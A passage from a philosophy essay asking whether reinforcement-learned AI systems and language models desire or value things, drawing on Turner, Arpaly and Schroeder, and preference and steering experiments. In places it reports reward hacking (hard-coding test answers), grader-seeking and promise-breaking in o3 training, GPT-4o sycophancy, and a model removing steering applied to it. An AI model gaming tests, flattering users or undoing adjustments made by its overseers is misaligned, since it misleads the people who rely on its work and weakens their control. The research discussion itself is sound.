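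With enough practice, both learners press left nearly all the time, and an observer would have trouble telling them apart. But adding 1,000 to both of the policy-gradient learner's scores doesn't change its chance of pressing left, because this multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. Only the difference between the scores matters, and it determines only how often the learner presses each button. Textbooks call such scores "preferences" but explain that they have no interpretation in terms of reward.

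If we add 1,000 to the value learner's estimates of 0.19 and 0, they become badly wrong. The learner presses left, receives 1, and cuts its estimate for left to about 900. The right button now has the higher estimate, so the learner presses it, receives 0, and cuts that estimate to 900. It keeps switching between the buttons for more than a hundred presses before it settles on left again.

The value learner's estimates can therefore be mistaken, as an appearance of good can be. The policy-gradient learner's scores can lead to bad results, but they don't estimate anything, so they can't be mistaken in this way. However, the value learner can be wrong only about how much reward a button gives, and nothing it learns could show that reward isn't worth having.

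Both buttons give their reward at once, but in most tasks the reward comes only after many steps. *Reinforcement learning*, Haas's guide for philosophers of mind, uses the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding has a high expected value because it leads to drinking. A learner can improve such estimates before the final reward arrives. If Monday's forecast gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60 per cent, we can lower Monday's figure without waiting for Saturday. Temporal-difference learning revises predictions of reward in the same way.

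Neither button learner represents what a press leads to, so both are habitual in the sense explained earlier. If someone swapped the payouts, the learners would have to find out by pressing. Haas also describes even more rigid behaviour, in which chickens keep pecking for hundreds of trials at a feeder that gives no seed. Natural selection favoured birds that peck at food, and a chicken can do so without comparing pecking with its alternatives.

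### Critics and search

An actor-critic system combines the two kinds of learner. The actor has scores like those of the policy-gradient learner, and the critic estimates the expected reward. At first the critic's estimate is 0, so a reward of 1 exceeds it by 1 and moves the scores 0.1 apart. If the critic then raises its estimate to 0.1, the next reward of 1 exceeds it by only 0.9 and moves the scores less.

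In this simple version, the critic affects behaviour only by changing the actor during training. If an engineer deletes the critic afterwards, the actor will press left just as often as before. If the critic's estimate was an appearance of value, it may help explain how the actor came to press left, but it can't be what the actor sees in pressing left now. Some current methods for training language models have no critic and instead compare each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same prompt.

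AlphaZero, by contrast, uses its evaluations to choose moves during a game. Its network takes a chess position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The program then explores possible continuations. At each step it follows the move with the highest total of

average evaluation so far + exploration bonus.

The bonus is larger for moves to which the network assigns a high probability and which the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.

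Suppose a knight move leads to a position that the network rates at 0.7 for the program, but the opponent's replies lead to positions rated 0.2 and 0.1, so the move's average falls to 0.33. A bishop move leads to positions rated 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which average 0.47. The search will tend to spend more time on the bishop move, and in a serious game the program plays the move it has explored most. Deleting these evaluations would immediately change how the program plays.

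AlphaZero's evaluations therefore play part of the role of an appearance of value, although they forecast a result that the rules of chess define and that its programmers chose as the reward. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* says that AlphaZero desires to bring the pieces on its digital board into a winning position. It doesn't attribute a wider desire to win chess matches, because if AlphaZero had that desire, it would try to persuade people to play against it. The paper combines a dispositional theory of desire with Dennett's intentional stance, so on its account a program that looked up the same moves in a huge table would have the same desire without evaluating anything.

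### A goal given in words

It is harder to say where a coding agent evaluates its options. Its language model first learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people then compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Engineers use the reward model's ratings as rewards for training the language model. When a program can check an answer, for instance by running tests, they can use the result as the reward instead.

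A language model can learn to exploit flaws in these ratings, so engineers often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

training score = reward − β × divergence from the original model,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* calls this penalty the main practical lever against such over-optimization. Its clearest example of the problem is sycophancy. If the people comparing answers give too much weight to support and confidence, training reinforces agreeing with the user. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025 after the update had looked good on its training signals.

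The reward model evaluates answers, but it is not normally used while the coding agent is working. Engineers can add it by having the language model write several answers and the reward model pick the best, but this comparison happens outside the language model. The test suite is also outside the language model, and works much like a planner's goal test. The agent may also compare two repairs in its notes, but that written comparison may not guide what it does.

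At each step, the language model assigns a score to every word or piece of a word that could come next. It turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula as the policy-gradient learner, but with many thousands of options instead of two. Adding 1,000 to every score would again leave the probabilities unchanged. So the numbers that most directly determine what the coding agent writes are not estimates of worth. The model may compute such estimates earlier in its processing, but researchers would have to find them by experiment.

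### Whether reward is the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a system trained with reward need not aim at reward, and that the common assumption that it must confuses what training does with what the trained system pursues. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward when it can either get reward or complete the task, but not both. A coding agent of this kind would prefer broken code that is recorded as passing to working code that earns no reward.

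Turner imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the behaviour, and that processing was probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot wasn't already choosing actions for the sake of reward, training had no such motive to strengthen. The robot may later learn that pressing the button would change its own future behaviour, and still have no reason to press it.

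Turner argues that training can select systems that get a lot of reward without making reward their goal, just as evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without making that their goal. Selection for reward also selects for whatever accompanies reward. If the robot gets a reward only when it reaches the one red object in a room, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as getting reward.

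He also claims that reward doesn't measure how good an outcome is, even if engineers intend it to. In the two-button example, an engineer may set the reward for the left button to 1 because she thinks pressing it is good. But in the policy-gradient learner, the 1 only determines how far the scores move, and afterward no part of the learner records that pressing left was good.

Turner later added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without giving the system a separate model of the world. He said he had not yet analysed such training when it starts from a pretrained language model. He also expected intelligent systems to acquire *some* interest in reward, though not as their main motive.

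In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replies that once a system understands the world well, doing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task, so training will favour that policy over time. Lukas Finnveden adds that this is especially plausible when reward always differs slightly from the task, as when a system can nearly always get slightly more reward by working out which action people will rate most highly. Steve Byrnes agrees with Turner that a system may come to want to complete the task before it thinks about reward, but claims only that it "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward.

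We also can't tell from the training method what kind of system it will produce. Suppose we use a policy-gradient method to train two networks on the buttons, then freeze their weights. One is a simple network that has learned to press left, and it keeps pressing left if we swap the payouts. The other receives a record of its recent rewards, and we trained it on many games in which the payouts sometimes switched. After a few unrewarded presses, it changes to the right button. The training method stored no value estimates, but it produced a network that keeps track of which button pays.

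Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* gives a different account of agents that plan with a learned value function. It compares such an agent to a person whose desires a little demon keeps editing. The desires stand for the value function, and the demon stands for the learning process that brings the values closer to the rewards received. If the agent gives an outcome a value of 10 and the reward turns out to be −5, the process lowers the value. The agent plans for outcomes that it currently values highly, and these need not include reward itself. A child who has learned to like sweets may later learn that sweets cause certain signals in her brain, without coming to want those signals. Her liking for sweets already predicts the reward, so the reward brings no surprise that would make the signals attractive as well.

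Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* illustrates the difference with an addictive drug. Taking the drug would produce a large reward, but many people avoid it because they don't want to become addicted. They judge the plan by the values they have already learned, not by the reward they would receive. A person addicted to alcohol may take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which changes the reward to match those values.

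Turner revised part of his argument in a later post, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. Language models already know about reward when this kind of training begins, so he now thinks the training could strengthen thoughts about reward more easily than he had thought. But he points out that when a model passes its tests by writing the expected answers into the code, it has found an unintended way to meet the specification, which doesn't show that it cares about reward. One reader replied that many people would stimulate their own reward systems directly if they could reliably do so, and that most people probably avoid drugs because drugs are a poor way to get reward.

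There is now some direct evidence from a large language model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied several stages of an OpenAI training run for its o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of the model from each stage on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. They then measured

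grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops.

The gap tended to grow between the early and late stages, while the models' responses to the other authorities changed less. In a test of honesty, the late model's willingness to break a promise in order to finish a task also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a model that others had trained to exploit its graders. The gap was 86 percentage points in that model, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

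This is good evidence that training made the model more sensitive to what it believed its grader wanted. It is less clear that the model was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because code in either style can complete the task. In one example, a late model was asked for a random odd number, with stray text indicating that a grader rewarded even ones, and it answered 4. That answer fits Turner's definition better, but it is only one example. Højmark and colleagues also say their measure doesn't distinguish wanting a grader's approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several nearby motives are about as plausible as wanting reward itself. None of this shows whether reward, or anything else, appears good to the model.

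### Desire as a state of the reward system

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder give reward a more central role. In 2014 they proposed that desires are states of the brain system that learns from reward, much as water is H2O. According to Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, they begin with what desires typically cause, above all intentional action, and look for whatever in the brain has those effects. They conclude that to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, meaning something that triggers a particular kind of learning, whether or not it is pleasant or deserved.

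One of their examples is Juan, an inexperienced dancer. When he matches his partner's step, she smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, which makes him more likely to step that way again, then the smile, or the approval it expresses, is a reward for him. On their theory, he therefore desires it, and he still desires it while asleep, because his reward system is still organized so that perceiving or thinking of her approval would help produce such a signal.

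According to the theory, Quinn's man with the radios doesn't desire that they be on, because a radio's being on isn't a reward for him. Pober concedes that we could imagine a second man whose reward system does respond to radios. On the theory, he would really want them on, though his behavior would make no more sense to us.

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system, but he thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong ones. They identify desires with states that track the reward an animal is receiving, while he identifies them with states that track the reward it expects. He imagines Marge, who is disgusted by the thought of frogs' legs, tries them to be polite and loves them. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, she seems to have desired them all along. In another example, Homer buys a chocolate bar he loved as a child, and his mouth waters, but when he eats it he finds it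 far too sweet. Their theory seems to imply that he didn't desire it. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that Marge had always wanted something that tastes like chicken and didn't know that frogs' legs do, but Pober finds it more natural to say that she had no desire for them before she tried them.

Pober's main argument is that a desire has to move us before we get what we want, but the brain registers a reward only when it arrives. He describes an experiment in which monkeys could get apple juice by pressing a lever when a light blinked. At first, certain brain cells became more active when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the cells responded to the light instead, while the monkeys could still act to get the juice.

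Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected this option because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober sees no reason why a desire can't represent something and be mistaken. If he is right, a desire is a little more like an appearance of good, because it represents things as being a certain way and can be wrong. But the mistake would be about how rewarding something will be, and connecting reward with goodness takes a further argument.

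Haas objects that the reward theory covers only things we want for their own sake. She proposes instead that an animal desires something if processes below the level of the whole animal attribute either reward or expected value to it. On this view, someone can want to grind coffee beans as a means to drinking coffee. She suggests that philosophers might eventually replace the concept of desire with these two technical concepts, and that this could help with puzzles such as weakness of will.

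Haas thinks reinforcement learning can also help explain perception. When experimenters show a face to one eye and a house to the other, people see the face and the house in turn. Rewarding one image tends to make people see it more, and punishing it tends to make them see the other more. She concludes that perception serves our goals as well as showing us how things are. This matters for views that compare desire to perception, because value may affect what we see before we form any desire about it.

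Haas describes reward as the "intrinsic desirability" of a state. This would make the guise of the good easy to extend to machines, since any system trained with reward would pursue what its training marked as desirable. But it wouldn't show that the system itself found anything desirable. Haas notes that in machine learning a researcher designs the reward to communicate what the system should achieve. No one designs an animal's rewards in this way, so its brain must somehow assign them to tastes, warmth and other sensations. Scientists still disagree about how it does so.

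### Desires when learning stops

These theories are about people and other animals, so the table's verdicts on machines are inferences. The middle column applies the reward theory to each design while it is learning, and the last column applies Haas's theory after learning has stopped.

| Design | Desires on the reward theory, while learning | Desires on Haas's theory, after learning stops |
|---|---|---|
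| Planner with a goal test | No. It doesn't learn from reward. | Doubtful. Passing a test isn't an estimate of reward. |
| Value learner | Weak case. Reward changes it, but it doesn't represent what the buttons bring. | Yes. It keeps its estimates and acts on them. |
| Policy-gradient learner | Weak case. Reward changes only how often it presses each button. | No. Its scores aren't estimates of value. |
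| Actor with a critic | Weak case. The critic expects reward but needn't represent what brings it. | No, if an engineer has removed the critic. |
| AlphaZero | Better case. It represents positions and learns from the results of its games. | Yes. It still uses its evaluations to choose moves. |
| Language-model agent | Possible, but the grader that supplies the reward is usually outside it. | Unknown. Its network may or may not contain estimates of value. |

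The last row matters most for the coding agent, because engineers usually stop changing a model's weights before they release it. A failing test after release doesn't change them. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, nothing can be a reward for a system that no longer learns from reward, so the agent would seem to want nothing for its own sake while it works. Pober's version has a similar implication, because he takes a desire to be a readiness to produce learning signals in response to signs of reward.

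This would be odd to say about a person. Suppose a drug stops a woman's brain from learning from reward for one afternoon. She gets hungry and goes out for lunch, and it is hard to believe she doesn't want it. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that her reward system is organized as it always was and that the drug only blocks its effects. That reply is harder to make about the coding agent if its rewards came from a grader that engineers have since disconnected.

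On Haas's theory, a value learner whose estimates have stopped changing, at 0.19 and 0, can still want to press the left button. The coding agent might likewise want the tests to pass, if its network contains estimates that guide its edits. A defender of the guise of the good could accept this and still deny that the button appears good to the value learner, because 0.19 is only a forecast of reward.

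The coding agent may also still be learning in some sense. The network that changed buttons after a few unrewarded presses had fixed weights, but its activity depended on its record of recent rewards. Similarly, when a test fails, the error message becomes part of the text that the coding agent reads, and it tries a different edit. If this counts as learning from reward, then on the reward theory the agent might have some desires while it works. But the agent may use a failed test only as information about the code, as a planner looking for the third floor uses a wrong turning.

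## Experiments on what language models prefer and pursue

We can find a button learner's value estimates by reading its code, but we need experiments to find out whether a language model contains anything similar. Researchers have asked models to choose between options, measured how much effort they put into tasks, and altered their internal states to see whether their choices change. Many of these experiments record only choices, which don't fully settle the question.

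### Alice and the vegetables

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that learns what a woman called Alice likes from what she chooses. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and she would make the same choice whether she enjoyed vegetables more or disliked them and ate them for her health. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she is thinking of her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

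Recording more choices may not help us learn what people value. A common method assumes that people choose between short sequences of events by the reward within each sequence. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also count the reward they expect later, as Alice does if she eats vegetables for her health. They prove that, given enough comparisons of single steps, the method then treats the long-run value of each situation as the reward of being in it. Vegetables would look as if Alice wanted them for their own sake. In a small artificial world, an agent that maximizes the mistaken rewards stays forever at a stepping stone instead of going on to the goal that made the stepping stone worth reaching.

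The coding agent's choices are just as ambiguous. Suppose it rejects a patch that passes most of the tests and chooses a rewrite that passes all of them. It may see something good in passing tests, or it may see good only in helping the programmer. It may also have learned to pick whichever option passes more tests, without seeing anything good in passing tests or in helping the programmer.

### Utilities fitted to forced choices

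Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Because a model's answers vary, the researchers fitted a bell curve to each outcome x, with mean utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that

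P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should pick the first about 84 per cent of the time.

The larger the model, the better these utilities predicted its answers. The largest models' preferences were also nearly always transitive, with cycles in under 1 per cent of sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities capture more than a habit of answering "A" or "B", though they fail to predict many answers.

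The method can hide one kind of instability. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always says "A" appears indifferent between the two options. Mikaelson and colleagues found less coherence in 2025, when they tested models on outcomes that specifically concern AI systems. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) reports that they found some graded preferences, but that these were often inconsistent with each other.

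The fitted utilities can also conflict with what a model says. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly. They fitted a curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b to each country, where N is the number of lives. If two curves have the same slope a and their b values differ by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). When the curves are fairly flat, a small difference in utility becomes a large ratio, so the figure of ten is better evidence of the direction of GPT-4o's answers than of the strength of any attitude behind them.

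Developers also ask their models directly about their preferences. Berg and Kaiser report that in 2025 and 2026 Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, included both welfare interviews and questions that models answered on a rating scale. Anthropic warns that the answers may mainly reflect training. One way to check them is to test whether a model will give something up for what it says it likes. Tagliabue and Dung did this in 2025 by letting models move around virtual environments, and found that the topics a model said it liked often predicted which ones it would give something up to reach. Ren and colleagues (2026) compared models' reports of how they felt with their choices between experiences, their choices between states of the world and their decisions to end conversations. The four measures agreed more closely in more capable models.

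Such agreement makes it less likely that the answers are noise. But well-written characters in novels are also consistent in what they say, choose and walk away from, and a language model trained on many novels could be imitating that consistency.

### Points against pain and pleasure

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted a method from the study of animals. If a hungry animal will put up with mild cold for better food but not with severe cold, this is some evidence that it feels the cold as unpleasant. The researchers told nine language models to choose 1, 2 or 3, each worth that many points, and to get as many points as possible. In some versions, they added that choosing 3 would also bring momentary pain, and varied its stated intensity. They ran each version 50 times. When the prompt mentioned neither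 pain nor pleasure, all nine models chose 3 every time.

When the prompt rated the pain from 1 to 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly took the points at low ratings and gave them up above some threshold. When the prompt described the pain in words, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Command R+ clearly switched like this, and Command R+ went back to taking the points when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus never chose 3. It refused to play in 78 per cent of runs with "extremely intense" pain but in only 8 per cent with "excruciating" pain.

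In a second experiment, choosing 2 came with a stated level of pleasure. GPT-4o gave up the extra point once that level was high enough, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet always took the points. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain no matter how mild it was, but tended to choose points over pleasure no matter how great the pleasure was.

The experimenters did not control whether the models felt any pain or pleasure in these games. The prompt only mentioned pain, and a model that knows how people respond to pain could make the same trade-offs by predicting what a person would do. Keeling and colleagues are suitably cautious, concluding only that some models have a fairly detailed representation of how strongly such feelings motivate behavior. The results for "excruciating" fit poorly even with that conclusion, because the strongest word should have had the strongest effect. They also show that a model's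 choices can depend heavily on whether a prompt uses a number or an adjective.

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) examines a model's internal activity as it makes choices of this kind. From the first layers onward, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish prompts involving pain from those involving pleasure. The direction that separated the two also correlated with the scores the model gave to the digits "2" and "3", with correlations between 0.69 and 0.86. But prompts about pain and pleasure contain different words, so a classifier could separate them without detecting anything that seems bad or good to the model. The correlation also doesn't show that the direction caused the choice.

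### Effort and distraction

Other researchers have given models a goal and measured how they pursue it. The grid-world study described earlier, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also tested whether GPT-OSS-20B would pursue things it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time.

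The model was shown the whole grid and could have worked out that there was nothing to unlock. Perhaps the key still seemed worth having, or perhaps the model had just picked up a habit of fetching keys, because keys in games and stories usually open something. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests for such cases, in which researchers intervene on a system to see whether it stores information about a goal or only appears to have one.

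Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully models use the abilities they have. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result the agent's abilities allow − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, and the model would average 17 cm if it fully used its measuring ability. If its towers actually average 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random, so its score is 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has.

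Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models could measure blocks as often as they liked, but each measurement was slightly off, so repeating measurements gave a better estimate. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, while most models fell clearly short. The tested models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which kept making up the results of their own actions.

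Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, and then went ahead with the measurements it had. This looks a lot like weakness of will. But Gemini may have had a competing aim, such as keeping its answers short, which Everitt and colleagues suggest training can instil. Or it may have written that it should take more measurements only because careful people write such things.

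The researchers also tried encouraging and discouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother", made them worse. This fits what defenders of the guise of the good would expect, which is that an agent does less when told that its work is pointless. But the result doesn't show that the work had seemed worthwhile to the model before, because the remark could also have worked as a hint that a careless answer would do.

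### Looking for an evaluation inside the model

To get past Alice's problem, we have to look at what produces the choice. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluative representations, such as representing ice cream as good, from descriptive ones, such as representing it as cold. They expect an evaluative representation to predict the model's choices across many kinds of options, to change when the model's preference changes even if the option stays the same, and to change the choice when researchers alter the representation.

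A state with all three features would be evidence for an appearance of value. If researchers reversed the state and the model's choices stayed the same, or if any other disturbance of the same size had as much effect, that would be evidence against an appearance of value.

Even a positive result needs careful interpretation, because models also have preferences that nobody would call evaluations. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) examines phrases such as "men and women", which most of us prefer to say in one order. It measured the strength of a model's preference from its internal activity, and changed the preference by steering, that is, by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to that activity. A word order can be more likely without seeming better, so we also want evidence that the internal state affects choices unrelated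 to familiar phrasing.

A failed steering test can mislead us too, because a slightly different pattern might still work. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the pattern that best detects a concept is usually not the one that best steers a model towards it. The two differed in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and concept they tested.

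### Good and bad states with the words held fixed

Berg and Kaiser probably come closest to testing directly whether an appearance of value drives choice. They collected short passages about good states, such as contentment and relief, and bad ones, such as frustration and dread. For each of seven open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, they subtracted the model's average activity on the bad passages from its average activity on the good ones, then removed patterns that also vary in neutral text. Adding the result to the model's activity pushes the model towards the good states, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the bad ones.

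Each model then "visited" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each and wrote a few sentences about each visit. The researchers steered the model during its visits to one zone, switched the steering off, and asked which zone it would continue in. The more positive the steering had been, the more the model tended to favour the zone where it had been steered. But steering had also changed the model's descriptions. It wrote of towering trees and birdsong in one zone, and of a silence that felt crushing in another. The model might have based its choice only on what it had written.

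The researchers therefore had the model write all its descriptions without steering. They then fed it the finished text again and steered it only while it processed the passages about one zone. A language model keeps intermediate results for the text it has already processed, in what engineers call the KV cache, so the steering left a trace there but changed none of the words. If S is the steered zone and U the other, the model's preference is

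m = log P(S) − log P(U),

and the effect of steering is m with the steered cache minus m with an unsteered one. An effect of about 0.7 doubles the odds of choosing S.

The effect had the expected sign and grew with the strength of the steering in five of the seven models. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B showed no robust effect. When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather *avoid*, the effects reversed, so the steering hadn't merely made one name easier to produce. Steering with patterns for indoors and outdoors, large and small, or fast and slow had smaller effects in the same five models. Most models could still repeat what they had written about a zone, which suggests the steering didn't work by disrupting their memory of it.

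This is good evidence that something like a stored impression of a zone as pleasant or unpleasant can affect a model's choice without being put into words. It is less clear whose impression it is. In another version, the visitor was a woman called Maya, and steering her visits shifted the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits had (the ratio of the two effects was between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested). The model's prediction about Sam, who had never been to either zone, shifted at least as much as its own choice did.

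Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steering mostly gives the *zone* a value, which then influences anyone who is choosing. This is encouraging for the guise of the good, because the thesis is about how the wanted thing appears, and a person who thinks a beach is lovely will also expect others to like it. But a sceptic can say that the model has only stored the information that the zone is pleasant and that people go to pleasant places. Sam's case fits the sceptic's account rather well.

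The way the effect arises in training helps a little in interpreting it. The researchers compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from different stages. The version trained only to predict text already had nearly the same pattern for good and bad states, but the pattern hardly affected its choices. Most of the effect appeared during direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to train the model to make the preferred one more likely. So a model can represent something as pleasant without being drawn to it, and further training can connect the two. This is roughly what we would expect if training turned a description into an evaluation, but also if it taught the model to play an assistant who picks the nicer of two options.

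In a final experiment, run on OLMo-2-32B alone, the researchers told the model only that they were making an "adjustment" to it and gave it a tool to clear the adjustment. It used the tool in about 35 per cent of turns under the strongest negative steering, 21 per cent at half that strength, 7 per cent under random steering and 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering. It seldom gave itself positive steering, and the statistics detected no difference in how often it did so after positive steering and after none. A person who found good states attractive would presumably ask for more. The model could also read its own writing as it turned gloomy, so it may have cleared the adjustment because its answers looked wrong for an assistant.

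### Preferences between tasks

Gilg and colleagues studied more realistic choices. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to carry out, from a pool of 6,000 tasks in mathematics, coding, fiction and other subjects, some of them harmful. They fitted utilities to each model's choices and trained a probe to predict those utilities from the model's internal activity. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, and the correlations were almost as high on topics absent from its training data.

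The probe's scores also changed when the preferences did. In Gemma, harmful tasks normally scored well below harmless ones, with an average difference of −4.52. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the difference became +1.15. A second program that encoded only what the conversations were about still scored the harmful tasks lower.

Finally, the researchers steered Gemma by adding the probe's pattern to the words of one task and subtracting it from the words of the other. Gemma picked the task with the added pattern about 99 per cent of the time. When they reversed the signs, it picked that same task about 1 per cent of the time. Random patterns of the same size had no effect.

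This meets all three of their conditions for an evaluative representation, at least in Gemma. But the same pattern also separates true statements from false ones, and steering with it can make Gemma carry out harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The pattern might instead represent something like "this is what I should produce here", which needn't be the same as "this is worth doing". Gilg and colleagues address a related suggestion, that the pattern only tracks obedience to the prompt. They reply that steering can make the model choose a task that goes against its assigned character.

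The results also raise the question of which agent sees the task as good. A probe trained on the ordinary assistant predicted other characters' choices better than the assistant's own preferences did. The researchers found no clear set of underlying preferences shared by all the characters. If the coding agent is a character in this sense, a single line in its prompt could change what looks good to it, and perhaps which agent we are talking about.

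This experiment found a striking result in Gemma, but the experiment with the zones found no robust result in it. Together, the results suggest that a pattern for preference may differ from a pattern for pleasant and unpleasant states, though the methods differ too much for the results to contradict each other.

### Emotion words and activities

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) connect preferences with emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions and extracted a pattern for each emotion from the model's internal activations. They then asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting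 data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone cheat old people out of their savings scored 583.

Activities that activated the pattern for "blissful" tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). When the researchers added the "blissful" pattern to the words for half of the activities, those activities gained 212 points on average. When they added "hostile" instead, the activities lost 303. On the usual chess scale, a gain of 212 points means that an activity previously chosen half the time would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time.

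These patterns respond to what the text describes as well as to its tone. In one test, a user cheerfully reported taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and feeling great. The pattern for "terrified" was stronger when the dose was dangerous, although the two versions of the message differed by only one digit. This looks much like a situation seeming bad to the model. However, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the patterns track whichever emotion matters to the passage, and found no lasting emotional state that belonged to the assistant. They also stress that these findings don't imply that Claude feels anything.

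The steering result has a weakness that recalls Alice. Adding "hostile" to the words for an activity may change only the model's evaluation, so that it values the same activity less, or it may make the model take the activity for a different and nastier one.

Han and colleagues (2026), whose work Berg and Kaiser summarize, extracted patterns from rewarded and punished runs of a neutral task. The patterns lined up with those for positive and negative emotions, tracked how well the model was progressing toward its goal, and affected whether it backtracked. A coding agent with such a state might find a failing test unwelcome in roughly the way Butlin's conditions require, because the state would make it stop and try something else. By Milona and Schroeder's rule, though, a state that tracks progress with the tests may represent only that progress.

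### Whether models can say what moved them

Anscombe's question "Why?" helps us only if the answer names what moved the agent. The experiment with fixed text shows how a model's answer could fail to do this. The researchers asked the model only to name a zone, but suppose they had also asked for a reason. The visible text was the same whichever way they steered the model, so an explanation based on the text alone would have left out what made the difference. It might still have sounded sensible, since the descriptions offered plenty of reasons for liking either zone.

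A model might do better if it could detect the hidden state. According to Berg and Kaiser, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) found that some open models can detect and name a concept that researchers have inserted into their processing of earlier text, but only with the KV cache. Lindsey (2025) found in similar experiments that models can sometimes do this, but not reliably. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make decisions in particular ways and found that the models could then report quantitative features of how they decided. Further training improved the reports. So a model's account of its reasons can sometimes draw on what causes its decisions, but we can't assume that it does in any given case.

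In one conversation from the experiment with the tool, OLMo-2-32B wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences and couldn't say how things were going for it, yet in the same turn it used the tool to remove the negative steering. The denial may still have been true, because a state can drive behaviour without being an experience. But anyone who relied only on the written answer would have missed the state that made the removal more likely.

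We could combine these methods to test the coding agent. We would first look for an internal state that rises as the agent's work goes well and that also affects which of two repairs it chooses. We would then tell the agent, truthfully, that the programmer has dropped the feature and nobody needs the tests any more. If the state fell before the agent stopped work, and raising it again by steering made the agent resume, that would be evidence that the agent had been working because the work seemed worth doing. If the agent stopped or carried on regardless of what we did to the state, that would count against this explanation. We could also ask the agent why it had resumed. If it said that users need reliable code, we would know that at least this answer in its series didn't reflect the actual cause, which was our steering.

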